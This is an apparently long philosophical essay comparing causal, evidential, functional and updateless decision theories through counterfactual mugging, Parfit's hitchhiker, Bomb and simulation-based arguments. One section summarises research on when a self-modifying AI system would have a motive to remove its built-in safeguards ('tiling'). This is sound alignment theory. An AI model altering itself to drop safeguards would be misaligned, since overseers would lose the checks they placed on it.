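Yudkowsky and Soares defend a closely related theory, functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented in a philosophy journal. A functional decision theorist asks which output of their own decision function would lead to the best outcome, whereas a causal decision theorist asks which physical act would have the best effects.

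Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, because both compute the same sum. Neither affects the other. A good predictor has, in effect, a model of the agent's decision function, so an agent that imagines its function giving a different output should imagine the prediction changing as well. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. In the notation used earlier, the rule is:

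- Functional decision theory: choose the act *d* with the highest E[U | do(F(*x*) = *d*)].

F(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision function for the observation *x*. The observation determines which output the agent is choosing.

An agent that sees two full boxes therefore compares the value of its function returning "one box" when both are full with the value of its returning "two boxes". If the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty, each output is worth the same as the corresponding policy. The agent therefore leaves the thousand, and by the same reasoning the traveller pays the driver. Functional and updateless decision theory give the same answer in both cases.

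Readers disagree about whether a functional decision theorist would pay Omega, because the answer depends on which probabilities go into the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their agent "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution". Such an agent still gives heads a probability of one half after seeing tails, so it pays. But they also allow an agent to use a world model updated on its observations, and one of their formulas for the transparent boxes problem conditions on the box being full. An agent that has updated on tails gives heads no weight, so it refuses to pay.

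On the updating reading, an agent could still pay the driver. When it imagines refusing, it imagines that the driver foresaw this and left it in the desert, so it no longer treats the rescue as fixed. The coin's landing does not depend on the agent's decision function, so the agent still treats tails as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to state the theory in terms of policies, but this does not settle whether an agent pays Omega, because it pays if it ranks policies by the prior and refuses if it ranks them by probabilities updated on tails.

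In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty. If a function returns "refuse" for some input, then supposing that it returns "pay" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and there is no good theory of what would be true in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz asks why the agent cannot instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that pays, which is an ordinary possibility. This would avoid the impossible supposition, but it would not settle whether the agent should keep the heads branch in its calculation.

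### Commitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. Precommitting takes foresight and can cost money, but an agent that does what it would have precommitted to do gets the same benefit without precommitting.

The argument is most persuasive in Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller who will act as though committed to paying gets the ride, and so benefits from a commitment they never made. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that acts as though committed after the coin lands tails only loses $100. Parfit would also deny that paying is rational just because committing to pay is. On his idea of rational irrationality, it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act in a way that is still irrational.

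Another argument starts from the view, generally held by economists, that a fully rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. Yet an evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If they see that box B is full, they will take both boxes, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will probably leave B empty.

A variant of the mugging shows the same thing. Suppose that after the toss, but before revealing the result, Omega lets an evidential decision theorist authorise a $100 payment that takes effect only on tails. Authorising it has an expected value of $4,950 to them, for the same reason that signing a contract before the toss would. If they know they would refuse after hearing "tails", they should therefore pay up to $4,950 to answer before hearing the result. An updateless agent gives the same answer either way, so it has no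 reason to pay to answer early.

A defender of the standard theories can accept this result. Ignorance is sometimes useful when other people respond to what one knows. A robber has less reason to threaten a clerk who does not know the safe's combination, but that does not make it irrational for a clerk who knows it to open the safe under threat. Similarly, information harms the evidential decision theorist here because a predictor responds to how they will use it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more fundamental objection, which is that followers of the standard theories end up with less. They think it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones so that they don't adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. This is again the dispute about how to measure success, and Schwarz and the payers have no common test for settling it.

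### An agent with no reason to replace its rule

Causal decision theorists who expect to meet predictors have reason to adopt a different rule for future cases while keeping the old one for cases already under way. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is unlikely to be correct if it advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible.

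Much of the interest in updateless choice comes from people thinking about artificial agents, which might be able to rewrite themselves. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that an AI system whose decisions are inconsistent over time has an incentive to modify itself, and that such changes are risky. Demski and colleagues want to know when a system built with safeguards would have no motive to remove them. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent has no motive to change it.

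Demski and colleagues prove that, for UDT 1.1, no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification if the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. In such a world, a policy that includes a step of self-modification has the same expected utility as one that produces the same outward behaviour without that step. Before meeting Omega, a causal decision theorist might rewrite itself to pay on tails. An updateless agent can already choose a policy of paying on tails, so it would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

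The theorem depends on the fairness assumption. If someone punished agents for being written in a particular programming language, any agent written in that language would have reason to change itself, however well it chose. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, including Schwarz's example of someone who sets out to punish functional decision theorists.

Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later judgement that it cannot yet predict. A real agent could not plan every response in advance. Demski and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for Dai's original version of UDT, in which the agent makes its choices one at a time without knowing exactly what it will choose later.

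That theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which act was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe their theorems as sketches, still far from practical advice about AI systems.

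For someone designing an agent that will meet predictors, stability is a good reason to prefer the updateless rule. It is a weaker reason for an agent that has already seen tails. If that agent has been updating all along, adopting the updateless rule now would cost it $100 in this game. Its old rule may even be stable by a different test, in which the agent ranks rules by how well each would do from now on, given everything it now knows. After tails, a rule of refusing does better on that test than a rule of paying. Stability counts in favour of paying only if one ranks the rules from the earlier point of view, which the refuser rejects.

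### Side bets on the coin

The policy of paying is worth $4,950 only on average, and a refuser may object that nobody ever receives that average. Side bets can turn it into a certain gain. Suppose that before the toss an agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds, and that Omega predicts perfectly. An agent that will pay if asked bets $5,050 on tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's result with Omega | $10,000 | −$100 |
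| Payer's result from the bet | −$5,050 | $5,050 |
| Payer's total | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuser's total without a bet | $0 | $0 |

The refuser cannot catch up by betting too. If the refuser stakes *X* dollars on heads, it ends with *X* on heads and −*X* on tails. The payer can then stake *X* − $5,050 on heads, where a negative stake means a bet on tails. The payer ends with $10,000 + *X* − $5,050 = $4,950 + *X* on heads and −$100 − *X* + $5,050 = $4,950 − *X* on tails. It is $4,950 ahead of the refuser in either case.

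Whatever even-odds bets the two of them make, the payer does better than the refuser in at least one branch. Such a bet adds as much in one branch as it takes away in the other, so the refuser's results on heads and tails always sum to zero, while the payer's always sum to $9,900.

The agent in Nesov's case cannot make this bet, however, because it learns of the game only after the toss. An agent with enough warning to bet might also have had time to sign a contract, and the case for refusing allows for that. The bet also doesn't change the choice on tails, since an agent that has just won $5,050 keeps all of it if it refuses Omega and leaves with $4,950 if it pays. The side-bet argument works against the objection that the policy of paying is a gamble, because fair bets can remove the risk. But it gives an agent that first hears of Omega after tails no new reason to pay.

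### Whether updateless agents ignore evidence

An agent that still gives heads a weight of one half after seeing tails does not doubt that the coin landed tails, though it can look as if it is refusing to learn. If someone offered it an ordinary bet on the result, it would bet on tails, because the best policy is to bet on whichever side it sees. It uses the prior to rank policies and the observation to determine which part of the chosen policy to carry out. Meacham notes that what the agent has learned also affects what it does under his rule, because a comprehensive strategy can prescribe different acts for different current credences.

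Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, and it wants the highest average score. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answers, because what it states after one series of draws has no effect on its score after another.

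Demski and colleagues show how the right response to evidence can depend on the predictor. In their variant of the mugging, the agent stands to lose $10 on tails or gain $100 on heads. Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand, and Omega shows the agent some trial tosses. If Omega bases its reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the expected value of paying is (1 − *t*) × $100 − *t* × $10, where *t* is the probability of tails given those tosses. The agent should therefore pay only if *t* is below 10/11. After ten trial tosses that all landed tails, *t* is 11/12, so an updateless agent refuses.

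Now suppose that on heads Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every series of trial tosses it might have seen. Paying after any one series then raises the chance of a reward after every other series, so the agent should pay whichever series it has seen. Both answers fit the earlier proof about when the best act is part of the best policy. An updateless agent acts differently from an updating one only where its act in one branch affects the others.

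Critics can still ask why an agent should rank strategies by its initial credences when it has better ones now. Meacham replies that the question is circular if "better" means better for maximising expected utility in the standard way. If critics instead want a reason to think his rule is correct, he answers that giving intuitively correct prescriptions supports a rule. By that standard, any case in which the rule's prescription seems plainly wrong counts against it. The rule also needs an account of which credences should count as the initial ones.

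The sharpest such case is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* restates. The last person in the universe, who has a happy life ahead, must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take, and the left-hand box contains a live bomb. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that the person would take the right-hand box on seeing it, and would otherwise have left the box empty. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The best policy, judged beforehand, is to take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb, because this nearly always saves $100 and almost never kills anyone. A functional decision theorist who sees the bomb therefore takes the left-hand box and dies to save $100. One defence, in a comment under *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, compares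 the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone who would take the left-hand box will almost certainly never see a bomb there, just as a traveller who would pay will almost certainly get the ride. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such choices look less absurd as a way of "cooperating with your past self". These replies explain why the policy is good, but they give the person looking at the bomb no reason to follow it. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 from an agent that will go on living, so someone could reasonably pay there and still refuse the left-hand box in Bomb. An updateless decision theorist cannot treat the two cases differently in this way, because updateless decision theory gives no extra weight to the branch the agent is actually in.

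## The view that acts and policies answer different questions

Payers and refusers mostly agree on the calculations. Handing over $100 is the worse act once the coin has landed tails, but paying on tails is the better policy before the toss. Several writers conclude that the two sides are answering different questions. One side is asking which act is best now, and the other is asking which policy is best to have. Both questions are legitimate, and paying is the wrong answer to the first but part of the right answer to the second, so both sides can be right.

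Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses arguments that start from a similar contrast, between evaluating acts directly and evaluating ways of deliberating. These arguments, which include Gauthier's 1994 account, then claim that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating, even against one's preferences at the time. The reconciling view accepts the contrast but not that claim.

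### One standard for acts and for people

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) uses two distinctions from moral philosophy. The first is between the things a theory might evaluate, such as acts, characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. The second is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. Players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

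Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over its life, and then judging each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. Rule consequentialism in ethics similarly judges a set of rules by its consequences and an act by whether it follows those rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. MacAskill therefore finds it odd to compare functional decision theory with the standard theories as if they were rivals.

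His alternative is global expected utility theory, on which the right act, disposition or anything else one might evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. He favours a causal version. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. Similarly, he thinks that paying in town is the wrong act for Parfit's hitchhiker, but that the right sort of person to be is one who would pay. MacAskill rejects Parfit's label "rational irrationality" because the act is irrational and the disposition it comes from is rational, so no single thing is both.

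MacAskill supports his verdict on the act with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields most. The traveller in town and the agent that has seen tails both have this certainty, so the principle rules out paying in both cases. His example of a violation is the Bomb case, where an agent that follows the best policy dies. Defenders of updateless choice reject the principle because under it only the outcomes that are still possible matter.

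The reconciling view is less clear about the second question. Schmied objects that MacAskill's theory fails in counterfactual mugging. An agent that has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero, whether it is evaluating acts or dispositions. By its present beliefs, a disposition to pay costs it $100 and a disposition to refuse costs nothing, so refusing is both the better act and the better disposition. The hitchhiker case is different because the traveller, once in town, still knows that the disposition to pay brought about the rescue. In the mugging, the two questions have different answers only if the agent judges the disposition by the probabilities it held before learning how the coin landed. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify the time at which their agents have the higher expected utility, but his own definition does not specify it either.

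Abram Demski told MacAskill that the relevant expected utility is the one calculated from the prior. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. He argued that, judged by the prior, this person should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that a policy can assign a different choice to each discovery. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected utility, calculated from the prior, than "choose avocado regardless". This answers the example, but it does not show that a person who knows the coin fell tails should still care about the prior.

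### Theories of action, policy and agent

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of intelligent agents, distinguishes three levels of theory in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory is about choosing the best action. A policy theory is about the best way to make decisions when the environment may read the agent's policy directly. An agent theory is about the best way to physically build an agent, so it must also consider limits such as computing power.

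On this scheme, action theory covers the traveller's choice at the cash machine. Policy theory covers the situation in the desert, where the driver's response depends on what the traveller would do later. MacAskill's remark that no human brain could carry out the calculations of any of these decision theories at every moment belongs to agent theory. He says he relies on rough rules instead. The best policy in theory may therefore differ from the policy of the best agent anyone could build.

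Wyeth is more sympathetic to paying than MacAskill is. Wyeth is fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct where it applies, but thinks it beats causal decision theory only in a very narrow range of problems, unless agents are simple programs that others can copy perfectly. Wyeth cares about which theories will help people build AI systems, and knows of no practical application for any policy theory. That is a reason to work on something else, but not a reason to refuse Omega, because Nesov's case stipulates a predictor good enough for the theory to apply. The predictor doesn't need a perfect copy of the agent either, because at Nesov's stakes being a payer is beneficial even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

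### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July 2026, Elias Schmied proposes a new name for what the payers are doing. Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" by resolving now that they will always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Commitment theory studies what this resolution covers, and the formulas of updateless decision theory become attempts to state the resolution exactly. Schmied leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory and uses commitment theory to study how people should make their future selves act irrationally.

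In Schmied's version of the hitchhiker, the traveller at the cash machine wishes they could keep the $1,000 and thinks paying is "obviously irrational". But they made the great commitment before going into the desert, and they cannot imagine breaking it. Schmied describes the traveller's motive as loyalty to their past self. Schmied's proposal keeps the practical advice of functional decision theory without claiming that paying is rational.

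Schmied thinks people can bind themselves in this way, much as someone can tell themselves at night to get up early and then do it. Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Schmied replies that the commitment is a psychological change that a person can bring about by thinking, which makes it more like treatment by Parfit's hypnotist than like an ordinary decision. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether the commitment would hold when the stakes are high.

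Schmied also calls the great commitment "tautologically good", which overstates the case. Like a contract, the commitment cannot affect a prediction that Omega has already made. Schmied replies in a footnote that, before committing, almost nobody has had a predictor study them closely enough for this to matter. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, so it cannot make the commitment tautologically good.

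The resolution is general, so it covers situations the person never foresaw. Someone who made it years ago would pay Omega on tails, even if they had never heard of the game. Schmied counts this as an advantage over MacAskill's theory and over theories based on particular plans.

Someone who first thinks about these matters after the coin has landed tails has no earlier promise to be loyal to. They could make the great commitment on the spot, but they would do better to keep the $100 and commit afterwards. The narrator of Schmied's story likewise says that they obviously wouldn't have paid before making the commitment, and is relieved to have made it before entering the desert. One could extend loyalty to a promise that the past self would have made if asked. But then the person needs a reason to honour a promise that nobody made, which is what critics of updateless choice have been asking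 for.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments on Schmied's post to giving up the word "rational". Dai sees rationality as part of what people should do, and wants a theory on which they should always do what is rational. He thinks it is too early to concede that people should make their future selves irrational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this would persuade more people now but cause more confusion later. It would also mean that paying the $1,000 is rational for the traveller in one sense and keeping it is rational in the other.

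Schmied treats commitment theory as a starting point in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series to which the post belongs. A commenter suggested that the rational algorithm to choose does not output the rational act. Schmied disagreed, and thinks that the act that looks irrational at the time is correct, but that explaining why requires metaphysics.

### Demski's reply

Demski's essay *Coherent Care* argues that the two sides shouldn't be reconciled by assigning each its own question. Demski distinguishes three stances on decision theory, which correspond roughly to Wyeth's levels. On the advice stance, decision theory is the study of good advice for someone facing a choice; on the design stance, it is the design of procedures that choose well; and on the naturalist stance, it is an attempt to understand agents as they occur in the world. Wyeth would split the three levels into separate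 fields, whereas Demski treats the stances as perspectives on one field.

Advisers tend to describe a problem by the agent's beliefs and desires at one moment, together with the acts available. Demski calls this combination a decision-point. A decision procedure maps each decision-point to an act. Demski defines a decision problem differently, as something into which one can put a whole procedure to see what happens. The problem may run the procedure at several decision-points, including ones Omega only imagines. A good procedure achieves high expected utility across a broad range of problems.

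Demski's argument for this definition starts with a case called Smoking Lesion, in which smoking and cancer are correlated only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Causal decision theorists who enjoy smoking will therefore smoke. But if they know that they follow causal decision theory, they know that they will smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so they cannot also believe that the statistics linking smoking with the lesion apply to them. The beliefs listed in the description of the decision-point are consistent with one another, so the conflict appears only when one tries to put a causal decision theorist into the problem.

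Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when that procedure is in use. There are two ways to make this exact:

- Observation calibration: each time the problem calls on the procedure, it supplies an observation, and the agent's probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation. Observations that never occur are exempt.
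- Subjective-state calibration: whenever the problem calls on the procedure with certain beliefs, even in a situation that Omega is only imagining, those beliefs must match how often things are as the agent takes them to be.

In Demski's version of the transparent boxes, Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. If the agent's procedure is to take both, Omega imagines the agent seeing a full large box, finds that it would take both, and leaves the large box empty. The agent never really sees a full large box, so its beliefs about what follows from seeing one are exempt from observation calibration. An agent whose procedure is to leave the small box does see a full large box, and correctly believes that it is full. The case is therefore observation calibrated for both procedures, so one can compare their results, and leaving the small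 box does better.

Subjective-state calibration gives a different result, because the agent that Omega imagines taking both boxes falsely believes that the large box is full. To repair the case, Omega would have to imagine an agent that knows only that the box appears full and allows that it may itself be part of Omega's reasoning. Similarly, in the mugging, an agent told "tails" could no longer be certain that the coin had landed tails. Demski sees this second condition as more favorable to agents that update, because it requires the agent to have the information it needs to choose well after updating.

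Demski mistakenly recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty. A commenter objected that anyone who sees an empty large box should obviously take both, and under the stated rule the commenter is right. Omega considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, so an agent who sees it empty gains nothing by leaving the small one. The advice would be right if Omega instead filled the large box for agents that would leave the small one on seeing the large one empty. The comparison between the two procedures still holds after this correction.

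Another commenter found Smoking Lesion the better defined of the two cases. If Omega is perfect and honest, someone who sees a full box cannot take both boxes, so taking both should not be an option. This difficulty arises only if Omega is perfect. If Omega errs 1% of the time, an agent that takes both will sometimes see a full box, and leaving the small box is still the better policy.

Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two conditions may be equally general. Anyone who shares this preference and judges procedures by their average results has to favour leaving the small box and paying Omega. Demski argues that the disagreement can then no longer be explained by people asking different questions.

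An adviser can object to the second condition. Calibration is a good reason to ask how an agent came to be in a situation, because an adviser who does not ask may attribute beliefs to the agent that it could not hold. But calibration does not require scoring the agent's act by an average over everything that might have happened. After the coin lands tails, Nesov's agent has accurate beliefs on Demski's preferred definition, and an adviser can accept that definition and still tell the agent to keep its money.

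Lewis made a related point when defending causal decision theory. Some argue that Newcomb problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent, because it would know its own motives. Lewis replied that we can still ask what a partly rational agent should choose. Demski answers that designers do not build flaws into an agent on purpose, and that it is unfair to blame a theory for bad results when its user has the wrong beliefs. But people do end up in situations that a good designer would have avoided, and they can still ask what to do.

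### Choices with a shared purpose

Demski's other argument takes the naturalist stance and does not depend on taking the designer's side. An agent in the wild is a collection of parts that serve related purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. With some exceptions, an agent's parts do not work against each other, and neither do its choices. Good advice serves the recipient's purposes, so it should not make their choices conflict. Advising someone to become a payer while in the desert but keep the fare once in town seems to create such a conflict.

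Much depends on what counts as a conflict. Under one test that Demski considers, there is a conflict if another procedure would be better when judged from at least one decision point and no worse when judged from any other. Refusing to pay fails this test in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that always pays does better than one that always refuses, whichever way the coin falls.

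In the original mugging, the agent makes only one choice, on tails. An agent that has updated on that result prefers to refuse, so paying would not be an improvement for it. By this test, refusing Omega involves no internal conflict, because the agent makes no choice on heads that could conflict with refusing. A traveller who plans in the desert to pay and then refuses in town is a better example of conflict. Even then, switching to payment would not be an improvement for the traveller both in the desert and in town, because the selfish traveller in town would rather keep the fare.

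Demski also sketches a more flexible test, which applies to the agent's uncertainty over what it cares about. One divides the possible worlds into groups and checks whether another procedure would do better in some group and no worse in any. If all the worlds form a single group, only the overall average matters, and paying is better because it averages $4,950 while refusing averages zero. If heads and tails are separate groups, paying yields $10,000 in one and −$100 in the other, while refusing yields zero in both. Each does worse than the other in one group, so the test permits either. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse Omega because it wants utility in the real world and not in some other one. The details are unfinished, but this is a large concession from someone arguing for updateless choice, because it means that a coherent agent can keep the $100.

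### Advice for someone who has seen tails

Someone facing Omega must either pay or refuse, so they cannot follow both answers when the two conflict. If the question about acts takes priority, they should refuse, as Parfit and MacAskill hold. They should pay if the question about policies takes priority and policies should be judged from the prior. Distinguishing the two questions does not establish which takes priority. MacAskill relies on Guaranteed Payoffs to settle that, but defenders of updateless choice reject that principle.

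The distinction is more useful to people who are not yet in that position. A parent hoping that a child will do well, or an engineer designing an agent, can ask which policy is best without deciding whether to hand over a particular $100. Someone who has already seen tails has to decide. In the discussion under Schmied's post, a reader suggested that a follower of functional decision theory should never end up facing the bomb. Schmied, who supports the theory, replied that its supporters still have to answer "if you are in the situation, what do you do and why?"

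## Whether the payer might be the predictor's simulation

One can defend paying while still judging each act by its effects, as the refuser does, by arguing that the agent doesn't know whether it is real. When it hears Omega say "tails", it may be a simulation that Omega is running to find out whether the real agent would pay.

### An agent that cannot tell where it is

Suppose Omega predicts by simulating the agent in such detail that the simulated agent thinks and feels as the real one would. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs the simulation, tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails, and watches whether it pays. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the real agent. Either way, exactly one agent hears "tails", and it can't tell from its experience whether it is real or simulated. It therefore gives each possibility a probability of one half.

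If the agent is real, paying costs it $100. If it is simulated, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. The expected value of paying is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The policy of paying had the same expected value before the toss. But here the agent has updated on everything it has observed, and it counts only the effects of its own act.

The argument was first made about Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used it to defend taking one box in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and the statistician Radford Neal did the same in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected gain from taking one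 box instead of two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the argument to a counterfactual mugging with a prize of $1,000,000, where the expected gain from paying is $499,950.

A commenter under that post objected that causal decision theory does not allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. Radford Neal replied that the real and simulated agents are two people making two decisions, and only the simulated one decides before Omega makes its prediction. The agent doesn't know which of them it is. He compared this to knowing that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild.

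If the argument works, MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs no longer rules out paying, because the agent isn't certain how the coin landed. But the argument changes Nesov's case. His agent knows that Omega is completely honest, whereas the simulated agent hears "tails" when the coin has landed heads. An Omega that was honest even with its simulations would have to say something like "either the coin landed tails or I am simulating you". The agent would then be unsure which was true, as Demski's subjective-state calibration also requires.

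The argument assumes that Omega predicts by simulating the agent, that the agent uses a suitable rule for assigning probabilities to being the real agent or the simulated one, and that the simulated agent cares what the real one receives.

### Predictors that do not simulate

Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has to simulate the person, because people can base a choice on anything in their memory. For example, someone who remembers a scolding at summer camp might count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" and take one box because the total, 27, is odd. Aaronson thinks a predictor that can foresee this must be able to foresee everything else about the person, and he counts any model that can do so as another copy of them. Radford Neal similarly thinks that anyone who doubts the need for simulation should explain how else the predictor could be so accurate.

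Commenters on Aaronson's post replied that the predictor only has to forecast one choice. One commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it.

This objection is stronger for counterfactual mugging, because at Nesov's stakes paying is the better policy even if Omega is right only 51% of the time. Omega could probably reach that accuracy by asking about the agent's character or its views on decision theory. An agent that knows Omega works this way knows that it is not a simulation and that paying will lose it $100 and gain it nothing. Similarly, Parfit's driver reads the traveller's face, so the traveller in town has no reason to suspect that they are part of the driver's prediction. The simulation argument therefore covers only some of the cases in which paying is the best policy.

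An agent that doesn't know how Omega works can still have reason to pay because it might be a simulation. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates the agent with probability *r*, and otherwise predicts from the agent's character. The chance that the coin lands tails and the real agent hears "tails" is 0.5, and the chance that it lands heads and a simulated agent hears "tails" is 0.5 × *r*. Paying is better if *r* × $10,000 is more than $100, so *r* only has to be above 1%.

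Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. Perhaps anything that behaves exactly as the agent does should count as the agent, and an accurate prediction always matches what the agent does. This would extend the argument to predictors that judge by character. But the driver's belief that the traveller will pay has no experiences and makes no choices, so it is hard to see why the traveller should wonder whether they are that belief.

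### How likely the agent is to be the simulation

The probability of one half depends on Omega running the simulation only on heads. If Omega runs it however the coin lands, an agent that hears "tails" could be the simulated agent on heads, the simulated agent on tails or the real agent on tails. Two rules for assigning the probabilities compete:

- Thirding makes the probability of each position proportional to how often the agent can expect to be in it, so each gets one third.
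- Halfing keeps the probability of heads at one half and splits the other half between the two positions on tails, so each of those gets one quarter.

The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Each time she wakes, she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

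If the agent is the simulation on tails, paying makes no difference to the real agent's money. Paying is therefore worth ($10,000 − $100)/3 = $3,300 by thirding and 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $4,975 by halfing, so both rules favour it. They disagree if Omega asks for $15,000, when the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $15,000 = −$2,500. By thirding, paying is then worth −$1,667, so the agent refuses. Halfing values it at $5,000 − $3,750 = $1,250, so the agent pays and follows a policy that loses money on average.

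Thirding gives the same answer as the policy calculation about whether to pay, because it divides the policy's value by the expected number of times the agent hears "tails", which here is 1.5. Radford Neal also finds the case for one third in Sleeping Beauty conclusive, for reasons unrelated to predictors.

### Whether the simulated agent cares

A simulated agent that wants money only for itself gains nothing when Omega gives $10,000 to the real one. Suppose it also loses nothing by paying. Then for a selfish agent that is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, so it should refuse.

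Radford Neal supposes that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one, or that the agent meant to give the money to charity anyway. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* says that the argument may fail here, but that a designer would want to build in this concern for the real agent. At Nesov's stakes, paying is better if the simulated agent values each dollar the real one receives at more than one cent.

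Even slight sympathy may be a new desire, and Schwarz's proposal to build agents that care about others has the same weakness. Whether the desire is new depends on what the agent already wanted. If it wants a particular bank account to grow, the real and simulated agents have the same goal and need no sympathy for each other. Aaronson similarly says in the comments on his post that the goal, by assumption, is to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. An agent that wants to be richer itself does need sympathy, but it doesn't have to care about anyone in an unreal branch, because if it is the simulation, the person who benefits is real.

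### When causal reasoning recovers the best policy

Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this approach extends beyond simple cases by looking for beliefs about one's location that would lead a causal decision theorist to the ex ante best policy. They judge policies evidentially, so a good prediction counts in a policy's favor even if the predictor relied on the agent's genes.

They call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent pays with probability *p* and Omega simulates it only on heads. The policy is then worth

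0.5 × *p* × $10,000 − 0.5 × *p* × $100 = $4,950 × *p*

The policy's ex ante value rises with *p* at a rate of $4,950, which is also the value an agent that might be the simulation assigns to paying. The two figures match in general because thirding adds up the effects of an act in every position the agent might occupy, and the same sum determines whether a small change in the policy would raise its ex ante value. No change can improve the best policy, so it is always ratifiable.

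Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for cases with only exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend it to any predictor whose behaviour could be reproduced by simulating the agent a fixed number of times and responding to the simulated acts. They also show that simulations are not needed if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. The agent instead assigns some probability to being the prediction, and treats its act as shifting what the prediction is likely to be. Suitable beliefs therefore exist even for many predictors that judge by character, but an agent may have no other reason to hold them.

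A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and gives the $10,000 only if both pay. Paying with probability *p* is then worth $5,000 × *p*² − $50 × *p*, so always paying is worth $4,950 and always refusing is worth nothing. Yet always refusing is ratifiable, because an agent that expects to refuse has no reason to pay. If it is one of the simulations, the other will refuse and Omega will give nothing, and if it is real, paying costs it $100. The worst policy, paying with probability 0.005, is also ratifiable.

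Cooper and colleagues find the same thing in a version of the prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. One twin has three ratifiable policies: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst. An agent that compares whole policies, as updateless decision theory requires, would choose the best one.

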